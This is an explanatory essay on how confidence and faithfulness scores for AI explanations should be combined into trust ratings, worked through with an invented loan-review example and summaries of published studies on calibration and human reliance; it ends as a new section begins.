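# Trust ratings for model explanations: how confidence and faithfulness scores should set them

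## What a trust rating on an explanation claims

A trust rating is a number or level, such as high, medium or low, that indicates how far a user should rely on an AI system's answer or on the explanation that comes with it. An explanation is any account of why a model gave its answer, such as highlighted inputs, a written reason, a reasoning trace (the intermediate text that a language model writes before answering) or a description of a feature inside the model. Some tools compute the rating from other scores, mainly one for the answer and one for the explanation.

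A hypothetical tool reviews loan applications. When a loan officer opens a file, it shows the word "reject", a confidence of 0.93, a list of four decisive factors, a faithfulness score of 0.81 and a green badge reading "high trust".

The badge could mean that the answer is correct and this applicant would fail to repay, which would give the officer grounds to sign the rejection. It could mean that the four listed factors produced the rejection, which would be grounds for copying them into the letter to the applicant. Or it could mean that the model used good reasons, ones the lender would be willing to defend, which would be grounds for letting the tool keep handling similar files.

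An answer can be correct, and its explanation accurate, even when the model's reason is a bad one. Suppose the model relied mostly on the applicant's postcode, the list puts postcode first, and the applicant would have defaulted. The answer is correct and the list is accurate, but few lenders would want to defend the reason. A high faithfulness score is useful here because it helps expose that reason, but a badge that turns the score into "high trust" hides it. If the list instead showed missed payments in place of postcode, the officer would see a respectable reason that the model never used.

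*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes "trust scores" that compare a model's prediction for a tissue image with the most similar cases in the model's learned feature space. These scores help flag unreliable predictions, but they do not explain the model's reasoning, and they can be high even when an artefact in the image drove the prediction.

### What the two numbers measure

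A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 offered as the probability that the model's answer is correct. If the 0.93 is sound, about 93 of every 100 answers with that score are right. The usual check is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the score and the share of correct answers. Researchers sort answers into groups with similar scores and compute

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |share correct in g − mean score in g|,

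where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N the total. If the loan tool gives 100 applications a score of 0.93 and gets 80 right, and gives another 100 a score of 0.60 and gets 58 right, the gaps are 0.13 and 0.02 and the error is 0.075.

Even a score with a small calibration error needs discrimination to be useful. Discrimination is how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever its absolute level. A common measure of it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A tool that is right 93% of the time and attaches 0.93 to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its score doesn't help the officer find the 7% that are wrong.

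The 0.81 is a different kind of quantity. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what actually produced the model's answer; a faithfulness score is a number that some test computes in the hope of measuring it. The documentation page AIX360's *Metrics*, which belongs to a toolkit of explanation methods, sets out one such test for a single row of data. The software removes each factor by setting it to a default value, records the effect on the model, and calculates the correlation between those effects and the importance that the explanation gave to each factor. For the loan application the test might run like this:

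| Factor | Importance in the list | Model's score for "reject" without it | Fall from 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Missed payments | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Time in current job | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Size of loan | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The correlation between the importance column and the last column is 0.81, which is fairly high, but the list still has its top two factors in the wrong order. Removing any one of the "decisive" factors leaves the score at or above one half, so if that is the cut-off, no single factor decided the case. The test also assumes that the factors contribute independently, which is hardly true of debt and loan size.

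The version in Quantus, another software toolkit, runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.81 is not a probability, so it does not mean that the list is 81% accurate or has an 81% chance of being accurate. Merging 0.93 and 0.81 into one rating therefore requires an account of how the two scales relate.

Even the label on a score can mislead. In an experiment reported in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models rated their own confidence as high, medium or low. The ratings did not predict whether the answers were correct, but they did predict how much the explanations helped with forecasting the model's behaviour, which is the paper's main measure of faithfulness. The pattern was consistent in the leading proprietary models, but smaller open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) did not show it as a general trend. For the proprietary models, then, this rating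 could indicate how faithful an explanation is, but labelling it "confidence in the answer" would be wrong.

### One word for several properties

Most current work on faithfulness starts from the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no sign that anything is wrong. The loan officer who reads "missed payments" when the model used postcode is in the same position.

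They therefore argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Someone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and anyone else can only report whether it sounds right. Comparing the explanation with an expert's reasons has a similar flaw, because a faithful explanation of a bad decision should look bad. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that also separates describing the model's decision process from giving the true argument for the task.

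Some scores deliberately combine plausibility with faithfulness. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such "trustworthiness score" for written explanations. It measures plausibility partly by similarity to an expert's explanation and partly by how stable the model's explanations are when the question is repeated or reworded. In the paper's opening example, a medical question about kidney transplants from elderly donors, the explanation scores 0.87 for plausibility, 0.47 for faithfulness and 0.61 overall. A user who sees only the 0.61 cannot tell which component is low, and low faithfulness is the more dangerous case because the explanation is still persuasive.

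Source accuracy is whether the statements in an explanation are true of the image or document it describes. If the list mentions two missed payments and the file records one, the list fails on source accuracy, regardless of how the model reached its decision. Commercial tools often call this property faithfulness. IBM's *Faithfulness evaluation metric* scores from 0 to 1 how well an output is grounded in the text supplied to the model, and AWS's *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance* defines faithfulness as avoiding hallucination with respect to retrieved texts. Both are reasonable things to measure, but an officer who saw "faithfulness 0.81" in such a tool would learn about the explanation's agreement with the file, not how the model reached its decision. Researchers also confuse the two meanings of faithfulness, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning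 with Large Language Models* (2025).

The difference is easiest to see with citations. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) consider a system that retrieves documents before it answers. Asked for the capital of Germany, it answers Berlin and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The document supports the answer, but the model may have produced the answer from its training and attached the document afterwards. The output looks the same either way. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. By their definition, the document must both support the statement and have influenced it.

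Even with the terms defined, faithfulness can only be tested by proxy, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Each proxy makes its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that what an explanation claims about a model depends on what people use it to assert. The loan list might claim only that the four factors mattered, or it might also claim that they mattered in that order or that nothing else mattered. A list can pass a test of one of these claims and fail a test of another.

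### Trust that should follow reliability

Whether the badge does any good depends on how the officer uses it. Engineers who study how people work with machines had terms for this long before language models. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with the machine.

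Disuse, in their account, commonly comes from false alarms, which often arise because designers forget how rare the event is. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 loan applicants would default, and a warning light comes on for 45 of them and for 95 of the 950 who would repay. Only 45 of the 140 warnings are correct. A loan officer who learns this may start ignoring the light, even when it is right.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), place trust between a person's beliefs about a machine and their use of it. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty, and reliance as a behaviour. Trust doesn't always determine reliance. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or doubt it but use it anyway because they lack confidence in doing the job by hand.

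Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how reliable the system is. Lee and See distinguish several ways for the match to fail:

- Calibration in their narrower sense concerns level. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and leads to misuse; distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse.
- Resolution concerns range. It is poor when large differences in the system's capability produce only small differences in trust.
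- Specificity concerns what trust attaches to. Functional specificity means that a person trusts particular parts of a system to different degrees, and temporal specificity means that trust moves with the situation.

Calibration and resolution of trust are the human counterparts of calibration and discrimination in a confidence score. A badge that reads "high trust" on nearly every file doesn't help with resolution, because the officer can't use it to tell more reliable outputs from less reliable ones. It also reduces functional specificity, because the loan tool both decides and explains, and a single badge can't show that the decision is probably right but the explanation is probably wrong.

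Lee and See also sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it as its designers intended). The correctness of an answer falls under performance, and the quality of the reasons for it falls under process. Faithfulness doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because it determines whether the officer's information about the process is accurate. An accurate account of a poor process should lower trust.

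They advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". In the research they review, trust rose with display features that had no obvious link to the system's capability, such as a balanced layout or a formal photograph of an author. A green badge may have the same effect. But displays can also carry useful information. In one signal-detection study, brightness showed how reliable each source was, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones. In its design guide *Explainability + Trust*, Google PAIR likewise says that users should know when to trust a prediction and when to apply their own judgement.

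A rise in trust is an improvement only if trust was too low before. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked people who score sleep recordings for signs of brief arousal how much they trusted each way of working. Mean trust was 8.4 for their own manual scoring, 7.3 for an AI system without explanations, and 8.8 for one with them. The paper interprets this, together with users' comments, as a strong indication of misplaced trust. The ratings alone do not establish that, because trusting a system more than oneself is reasonable if it scores better. They do show that explanations can raise professionals' trust in a system above their trust in their own scoring, but a trust questionnaire cannot measure whether the higher trust is deserved.

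### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used the Trust in Automation questionnaire, in which people rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Total trust rose significantly with visual, rule-based and verbal explanations, with no significant difference between the formats. Scores also rose on the subscale for propensity to trust, which Lee and See describe as a difference between people. If a few explanations can raise it, the questionnaire probably measures some general goodwill as well as people's judgement of the system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) combined ratings of trust and trustworthiness into one measure and analysed people's estimates of the model's accuracy separately.

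Behavioural measures look at what people do. The simplest is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the model's output. It needs to be split by whether the model was right. Over-reliance is then the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and under-reliance the share of correct outputs that a person rejects. Consider two officers who each review 100 applications, of which the tool gets 80 right:

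| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, of 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Agreement with the tool | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 50% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 0% |
| Correct final decisions | 82 | 90 |

Agreement is identical, and B makes eight more correct decisions. An officer who accepted everything would score 100% on agreement and get 80 right.

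Agreement is also a weak measure of the tool's influence because the officer might have reached the same decision without it. To isolate that influence, experimenters can ask for a decision first, then show the output and count how often people who disagreed switch to it. If an officer disagrees with the tool on 30 files and changes 12 decisions to match it, the switching rate is 40%. This rate also needs to be split by whether the output was correct, because the total counts switches to correct and wrong outputs the same.

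Questionnaires and behavioural measures of trust can give different results in the same experiment. In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025), participants looked at a face and guessed both the emotion and what the model would predict. Trust counted as appropriate when the two guesses matched on images the model classified correctly and differed on images it got wrong. Groups that saw different explanations differed significantly on this measure but not on the trust questionnaire.

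None of these measures tests whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model works.

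## Theory: how two scores should become one rating

Even a perfectly accurate faithfulness score may not help a loan officer decide whether to sign a rejection. A sound method of combining scores therefore has to start from the decision the rating is meant to support.

### The decision behind the rating

The officer has the tool's answer in front of her and can either rely on it or check it by working through the file herself. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct given the scores on the screen, L the loss from relying on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check. Suppose for now that a check always finds the right answer and that relying on a correct answer costs nothing. Her expected costs are then

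rely: (1 − p) × L
check: c

and relying is cheaper when p > 1 − c/L.

If a wrong decision costs five times as much as a check (L = 5, c = 1), she should rely on the answer when p exceeds 0.8. The threshold rises to 0.95 if a wrong decision costs twenty times as much, and falls to 0.5 if it costs twice as much. An office with a threshold of 0.8 should therefore rely on an answer that has an 85% chance of being right, while one with a threshold of 0.95 should check it, so there can be no universal cut-off for "high trust". The threshold can also differ between answers from the same tool, because approving someone who defaults usually costs a lender more than turning away someone who would have repaid.

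Real checks miss some wrong answers. If a check finds only a share d of them, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(dL). With d = 0.8, it falls from 0.8 to 0.75, because a less effective check is worth doing only when the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the same reasoning to security operations centres, where analysts decide whether to escalate or close each alert from intrusion-detection software. They assign a loss of 10 to a missed attack and 1 to a false alarm, so an analyst should escalate an alert when the probability of an attack is at least 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09, and close it only when it is at least 91% likely to be harmless. The formula above would give 90% because it counts the loss from every investigation, whereas they count it only when the alert turns out to be false.

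They compared three rules on a public set of labelled network traffic, using two standard classifiers:

| Rule for escalating | Logistic regression: missed attacks | Logistic regression: total cost | Random forest: missed attacks | Random forest: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of at least 0.5 | 23,693 | 249,889 | 27,400 | 286,034 |
| Raw score of at least 0.7 | 32,490 | 334,185 | 27,509 | 282,771 |
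| Calibrated score of at least 0.09 | 2,286 | 43,256 | 77 | 18,777 |

The third rule cut the cost by a factor of about 6 with one classifier and 15 with the other. These results come from simulations in which a fixed rule stands in for the analyst. The paper describes a planned study with 40 participants but reports no results from people. The third rule also changed both the scores and the cut-off, so the comparison can't separate the effect of calibration from that of the lower cut-off, which alone could account for most of the gain.

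The paper adds a safeguard that escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, even below the threshold. But the threshold is 0.09, so these alerts are already escalated and the safeguard never changes a decision. A score near 0.5 means that the model is unsure, whereas the hard cases for the analyst are those near 0.09.

### The four combinations

If each score is either high or low, the loan officer can meet four situations:

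| Confidence | Faithfulness | The answer | The explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Probably correct | Probably shows the model's actual reasons |
| High | Low | Probably correct | Should not go into the letter to the applicant |
| Low | High | Needs a check | Can show where the model went wrong |
| Low | Low | Needs a check | Offers little help with the check |

The scores are hardest to combine when they disagree. If confidence is high but faithfulness is low, the officer may be justified in signing the rejection but not in repeating the stated reasons. When confidence is low and faithfulness is high, the explanation is useful because it can show why the answer may be wrong. A faithful list of reasons that puts postcode first would expose the problem immediately, so faithfulness alone is not evidence that the answer is correct.

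It becomes evidence only if faithful explanations are more common with correct answers than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Write the chances of a correct answer as odds (correct to wrong); then

odds after seeing high faithfulness = odds before × (share of correct answers with high faithfulness ÷ share of wrong answers with high faithfulness).

If the two shares are equal, the faithfulness score adds nothing about correctness, however well it measures faithfulness. The ratio could be above 1 if a model is harder to explain on unfamiliar cases. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found a similar pattern in programs that detect manipulated video. Across methods of making fakes, the detectors' heat maps were more faithful where the detectors were better at telling real from fake (a correlation of 0.94). This comparison is between kinds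 of fake, though, so it doesn't show that a faithful heat map indicates a correct answer within one kind. The ratio could be below 1 if, for example, a loan model falls back on postcode for difficult files, because it would then be easy to explain faithfully on the files where it does worst.

Faithfulness can also affect the decision by making answers easier to check. Suppose an accurate list of reasons reduces the effort of checking a file from 1 to 0.3. The threshold for relying on an answer without checking then rises from 0.8 to 0.94, so an answer that is 92% likely to be correct becomes worth checking. A good explanation can therefore be a reason to check more often, whereas a green badge would suggest checking less. A rating that only adds points for faithfulness cannot represent this effect.

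### Five rules on 1,000 loans

The common rules for combining scores are easiest to compare on the same data. In this invented example, a lender knows the right answer for 1,000 loan cases. The tool gave each a confidence of 0.95 or 0.60 and a faithfulness score of 0.90 or 0.40:

| Confidence | Faithfulness | Cases | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 500 | 460 | 92% |
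| 0.95 | 0.40 | 200 | 178 | 89% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 100 | 58 | 58% |

Confidence separates the cases well, and faithfulness makes little difference once confidence is known.

The average, the product and the minimum can be calculated directly from the two scores. A gate gives no rating when faithfulness is below a floor, here 0.5, and otherwise uses the confidence score as the rating. A fitted table replaces the scores with the share of correct answers the lender observed in each group. The costs below assume L = 5 and c = 1, reliance on ratings above 0.8, and a check whenever there is no rating.

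| Rule | 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.95 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.40 | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 610 |
| Average | 0.925 | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 700 |
| Product | 0.855 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 700 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 700 |
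| Gate | 0.95 | none | 0.60 | none | n/a | n/a | 700 |
| Fitted table | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.73 | 610 |

The expected calibration error of the product is

0.5 × |0.92 − 0.855| + 0.2 × |0.89 − 0.38| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.54| + 0.1 × |0.58 − 0.24| = 0.18.

More than half of that error comes from the second group, where the product gives 0.38 to answers that are right 89% of the time. Confidence alone produces only two groups. Of the 700 answers scored 0.95, 638 are correct, and of the 300 scored 0.60, 178 are. The gaps are 0.039 and 0.007, which gives an error of 0.03. The fitted table has zero error here because its ratings are the shares of correct answers in these same cases. Its error would be larger on new cases.

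Discrimination is the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer scores higher, with ties counted as half. The 816 correct and 184 wrong answers make 150,144 pairs. Using confidence alone, the correct answer scores higher in 77,836 pairs and ties in 61,272, so discrimination is (77,836 + 30,636) / 150,144 = 0.72. The product's discrimination is only 0.66 because it ranks the third group (0.54) above the second (0.38), even though 89% of answers in the second group are correct and only 60% in the third.

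A wrong ranking is harder to repair than a wrong level. If a designer picks 0.5 as a natural cut-off for the product, officers will rely on the first and third groups and check the other two. That produces 40 + 80 wrong decisions at 5 each and 300 checks at 1 each, a total of 900. The total would be 1,000 if officers checked every file and 920 if they relied on every answer, so using the scores would save almost nothing. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 reduces the total to 700, but no cut-off on the product can reach 610, because officers would have to rely on the second group while checking the third, which the product ranks higher. Standard recalibration doesn't help if it must preserve the order of the scores. The best it can do is merge the second and third groups at 298 correct of 400, or 74.5%, which is still below the threshold.

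### What each rule assumes

The product and the minimum are ways to estimate a different quantity that the officer might want, the probability that the answer is correct and the explanation is faithful. If the two scores were the separate probabilities of these, scores of 0.95 and 0.90 would put the joint probability between 0.85 and 0.90. The product, 0.855, is exact if the two are independent, and the minimum, 0.90, is the highest value possible. The average, 0.925, is too high to be the joint probability. But a faithfulness score is usually not a probability, and independence is doubtful because *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that stated confidence predicted how faithful the explanations were. Even an exact joint probability would be too strict for an officer who only has to decide whether to sign.

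When two scores are averaged, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) averages an explanation's robustness and fidelity into a "Trust Score", with equal weights by default. Robustness is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and fidelity is meant to capture whether the model relies on the factors that the explanation lists. The paper's test case is a set of models that classify the severity of malnutrition, using 253 records from Madagascar.

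The Trust Score does not depend on whether predictions are correct, so it can rise while a model's performance falls. In the paper, retraining a neural network with restrictions intended to prevent overfitting lowered its discrimination on test cases from 0.999 to 0.888 but raised the Trust Score for one type of explanation from 0.729 to 0.807. This is consistent with the score's purpose, which is to audit explanations, but it would mislead anyone who took "trust" to cover the prediction. The fidelity formula is also flawed, because it gives values near 1 when removing the listed factors leaves the prediction unchanged, although the paper describes such values as a sign that the factors matter.

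Whether an average or a product works better also depends on the measure. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of combining two scores for explanations. The average had the lowest calibration error, while the product best separated correct from incorrect answers.

A gate is easier to justify. It allows use of the tool only when the explanation is faithful, which makes sense where the law or the lender's policy requires reasons for each decision. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) develop a strict version that withholds both answer and explanation when the explanation's estimated quality falls below a threshold. They train the estimator on labelled examples, using measures of faithfulness and stability together with people's judgements. They suggest setting the threshold so that the share of cases withheld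 matches either what staff have time to handle or the share of poor explanations in the training data.

The experiments also show that a model's confidence can't be used to judge how good its explanations are. In one, football followers rated explanations of a model that predicts whether a shot will score. The model's confidence separated well-rated from poorly rated explanations no better than chance (0.46, where 0.5 is chance), while the trained estimate scored 0.64. Those ratings reflect plausibility more than faithfulness. On a sleep-staging dataset, where the labels combined faithfulness, stability and simulated judgements of plausibility, confidence scored 0.24, meaning that more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

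Neither way of setting the floor accounts for the consequences of a wrong decision. In the loan example, the gate sends 300 cases to the officer without a rating, and the tool was right on 236 of them. If the lender needs faithful reasons for every decision, sending them may be worthwhile. If it only needs correct decisions, confidence alone would send the officer 90 fewer such cases.

### When faithfulness earns its place

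In the example, the fitted table and confidence alone both have a cost of 610 because adding faithfulness doesn't change any decision. Officers rely on the first two groups and check the others either way. Among high-confidence cases, 72% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones had high faithfulness, so a high faithfulness score raises the odds of a correct answer only from 10.3 to 11.5.

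If instead only 140 of the 200 answers in the second group were correct, their accuracy of 70% would fall below the threshold of 0.8. Confidence alone can't distinguish them from the first group, and since 600 of the 700 high-confidence answers would be correct (86%), officers would still rely on all 700. The cost would be 100 wrong decisions at 5 each plus 300 checks, or 800. With the fitted table, the second group would be checked too, which would lower the cost to 700.

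The average, product, minimum and gate give the same ratings as before because none of them uses outcomes. With a cut-off of 0.8 they also cost 700 in the changed example, so they happen to be right in only one of the two versions. The lender can find out which version it is in only from its records. It should include faithfulness in a rating of the answer only if its data show that doing so improves decisions.

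When scores take many values, a table needs too many cells, and a regression can replace it. A logistic regression predicts the log-odds of a correct answer as a weighted sum of the scores and learns the weights from cases with known outcomes. *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, combines eight diagnostic scores, including how stable the answer is when the question is repeated or reworded. By default it uses weights set by hand, but it can instead use a logistic regression fitted to validation cases.

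In a plain weighted sum, faithfulness shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every level of confidence. In the changed loan example, however, high faithfulness raises the share correct from 70% to 92% where confidence is high, and only from 58% to 60% where confidence is low. To capture this difference, a regression needs an extra term for the combination of the two scores.

Whichever method a designer uses, the cases must be held out from the model's training. A fair comparison then fits one rating with faithfulness and one without, and compares the losses each would produce on a further set of cases. Otherwise the rating with more inputs will look better simply because it can fit more of the chance patterns in the data.

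Loans also pose a problem that no formula solves, because the lender learns whether an approved applicant repays but never whether a rejected one would have. The lender can therefore use a table built from its own records to test the tool's approvals but not its rejections. To test the rejections, the lender would have to approve a random sample of the applicants the tool rejects, or accept a weaker standard such as a second officer's judgement.

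### Levels, sampling error and rechecking

Many tools show high, medium and low instead of a number. Each level should correspond to an action the user can take. Two possible actions need one threshold and therefore two levels. A third level needs a third action, such as a quick look that costs 0.25 and catches half of the wrong answers. Relying is then best above 90%, a quick look between 70% and 90%, and a full check below 70%. In the original example, this makes the first group high, the second medium and the other two low. The total cost falls only from 610 to 605, so a medium level is hardly worth having for this lender.

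There may also be too few cases to support such a fine division. The 89% in the second group comes from 178 of 200 cases, so its standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 200), or about 0.022. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, giving 89% ± 4 points, which is clearly above 80% but could be on either side of 90%. The first two groups differ by 3 ± 5 points, which is compatible with faithfulness having no effect. In the changed example, they differ by 22 ± 7 points, so the case for using faithfulness is strong.

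Estimates from small groups are less certain. If 18 of 20 answers are correct, the share is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Rarely used confidence levels have this problem because they contain few cases. The language models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* seldom rated their confidence as low, so the margins of error for that level were wide. When a group's interval straddles the threshold between two trust levels, a cautious designer gives it the lower level or merges it with a neighbouring group until more cases arrive. The display can also show the evidence, such as "89% of 200 similar cases were correct (85% to 93%)", which is more informative to an officer than "high trust".

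Software can miscalculate calibration error when many cases have the same score, as they do in a table with four cells. Some software sorts cases by score and cuts them into bins of equal size, leaving tied cases in their original order. If 1,000 answers all have a score of 0.80 and 800 of them are correct, the calibration is perfect. But if the file lists the correct answers first, ten bins of 100 would include eight with only correct answers and two with only wrong ones, and the calculated error would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Biswas found this flaw after it had produced false results in an earlier version of the same work. Keeping tied cases in one bin avoids it.

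A fitted rating also goes out of date. In the deepfake experiments, Biswas fitted a correction to the detector's scores on familiar material, then applied it unchanged to fakes made by other methods. The calibration error grew as the detector got worse at separating real from fake (correlation −0.98). Refitting with labelled examples of the new material reduced the error to between 0.008 and 0.06 in all 61 configurations tested, even where the detector did slightly worse than chance. Without labels, the average uncertainty of the detector's scores over a batch still identified the methods on which the unchanged correction failed (discrimination 0.99). This is a single-author preprint on one kind of task, so the figures may not apply to loans, but the need for fresh labelled cases probably does.

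For pathology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends setting trust thresholds separately for each site or scanner and comparing the scores with known errors and with how often pathologists disagree. A lender would have similar reasons to recheck after updating the model or entering a new market. New officers may also take longer over a check or miss more errors, which changes c and d even if the model stays the same. Once a rating is in use, officers mostly check files with low ratings, so errors in highly rated files go unrecorded. The lender can keep the table accurate by also checking a small random sample of files at every rating level.

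### Users who know something the tool does not

When the officer knows only what is on the screen, a single threshold on a calibrated probability is the best possible rule. But lenders keep officers in the process partly because officers know things that are not on the screen, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that calibration is not enough when they do.

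They assume that a sensible person follows a monotone rule, meaning that if she relies on an answer at given levels of her own confidence and the tool's, she also relies on it when either level rises and the other doesn't fall. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which every monotone rule does worse than the best rule, even though the tool's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a sound guide on average.

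A hypothetical set of 600 files shows how this can happen. Before seeing the tool's score, the officer notes whether she is comfortable with its answer or doubts it.

| Tool's confidence | Officer's view | Files | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Doubtful | 100 | 83 | 83% |
| 0.85 | Comfortable | 100 | 87 | 87% |
| 0.95 | Doubtful | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 0.95 | Comfortable | 360 | 352 | 98% |

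The tool is perfectly calibrated, with 170 of 200 answers correct at 0.85 and 380 of 400 at 0.95. The officer's view is also informative, because the answers she is comfortable with are right 95% of the time and the ones she doubts are right 79% of the time. But her doubts have different causes at the two scores. At 0.85 she usually doubts the answer because the file contains little information, which the tool's score already reflects. At 0.95 the file looks excellent, and she doubts the answer because she has heard that the applicant's employer is about to close.

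With a threshold of 0.8, she should check only the 40 files where she is doubtful and the tool is most confident, at a cost of 230. But she would then have to trust the tool less at 0.95 than at 0.85 whenever she has doubts, and few people would discover such a rule. The best monotone rule is to check every doubtful file, at a cost of 245. The loss is modest here, but it arises even with a score that passes every test of calibration. A rating from a fitted table has the same weakness, because it too is correct only on average over whatever the officer knows.

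Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez instead ask for alignment, which means that the share of correct answers should not fall when the person's confidence and the tool's confidence both rise or stay the same. If that share never falls by more than a small amount α, apart from a similarly small fraction of cases, some monotone rule comes close to the best rule. With the costs used here, their bound on the extra cost is 7α per file.

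One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The officer would record her view first, and the tool would then show 0.83, 0.87, 0.70 or 0.98 in the four cases above. A simple threshold of 0.8 would work again. This method requires more data, because each level of her confidence needs enough cases, and it adds a step for her on every file.

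The 2023 paper tested the idea on existing records of people who classified paintings, cities, sarcastic comments and incomes with help from an AI system. People raised their confidence more when the system's confidence was higher, as the monotone assumption predicts. They did better with the system's help than alone on all four tasks, but they beat the system only on the cities task, where alignment was best. The tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and the paper advises caution.

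The later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), controlled alignment directly by biasing which cards people saw in a game. The 703 players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile. They then saw the confidence of a perfectly calibrated AI and could change their guess. When a first guess was poor, people in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best available guess.

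Those groups also saw different cards, so they differed in the players' own information as well as in how well it matched the AI's. A fourth group tested something closer to what a designer could do. Its cards were biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the AI's confidence was recalibrated to the players' own. The gain was about 2 points, and the evidence for it was strong only when the first guess had been good. The theory identifies a real limit on calibrated scores, and the one direct test of the remedy so far showed a small benefit in a card game.

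### Two ratings or one

The case for two ratings is that the officer makes separate decisions about the signature and the letter, and mistakes in them have different consequences. For the 200 files with high confidence and low faithfulness in the original example, the fitted table gives 89%, which is right for the signature but might encourage her to copy reasons that the model never used. The product gives 0.38, which would discourage her from copying those reasons but would also send her to check decisions that are mostly sound. With two ratings, she could sign the decision and work out the reasons herself. The ratings would also show whether a doubtful answer comes with a reliable account of how it arose, which matters when she checks it.

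The second rating is harder to produce. A lender eventually learns whether an approved applicant repaid, but no later event shows whether a list of factors described the model accurately. Designers therefore can't match faithfulness scores to outcomes as they can for correctness, and a percentage would suggest more than they know. It is safer to describe the test result in words, such as "removing these factors changed the model's score by about as much as the list implies".

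The case for one rating is strongest when the user has only one decision to make. If an analyst can only escalate or close an alert and knows nothing beyond the screen, the probability of an attack given all the scores contains everything relevant to that choice. If the scores were shown separately, she would have to combine them in her head. She might well average them, treating 0.95 and 0.40 as a mediocre result when answers with those scores were correct 89% of the time in the records. A second number also takes time to read, and a user may take high faithfulness as evidence that the answer is correct even where the data show no connection between the two.

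A single rating is therefore defensible if designers fit it to outcomes and label it with the outcome it predicts, such as "chance that this answer is correct". If users also pass on the explanation, as loan officers do, it is better to keep that rating for the answer and add a separate one for the explanation.

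## Tests of confidence scores against known answers

A rating fitted to outcomes still starts from a confidence score. What that score can miss depends on how the tool produces it.

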